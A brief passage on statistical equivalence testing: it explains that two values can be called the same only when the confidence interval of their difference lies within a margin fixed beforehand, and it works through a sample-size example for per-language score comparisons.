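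An author can claim that the values are the same only if the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within a range the author defined beforehand as too small to matter. Failing to find a difference is not enough. If that range is 0.1 points either side of zero and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, this takes at least 500 independent replies per language, even if the measured difference is exactly zero.
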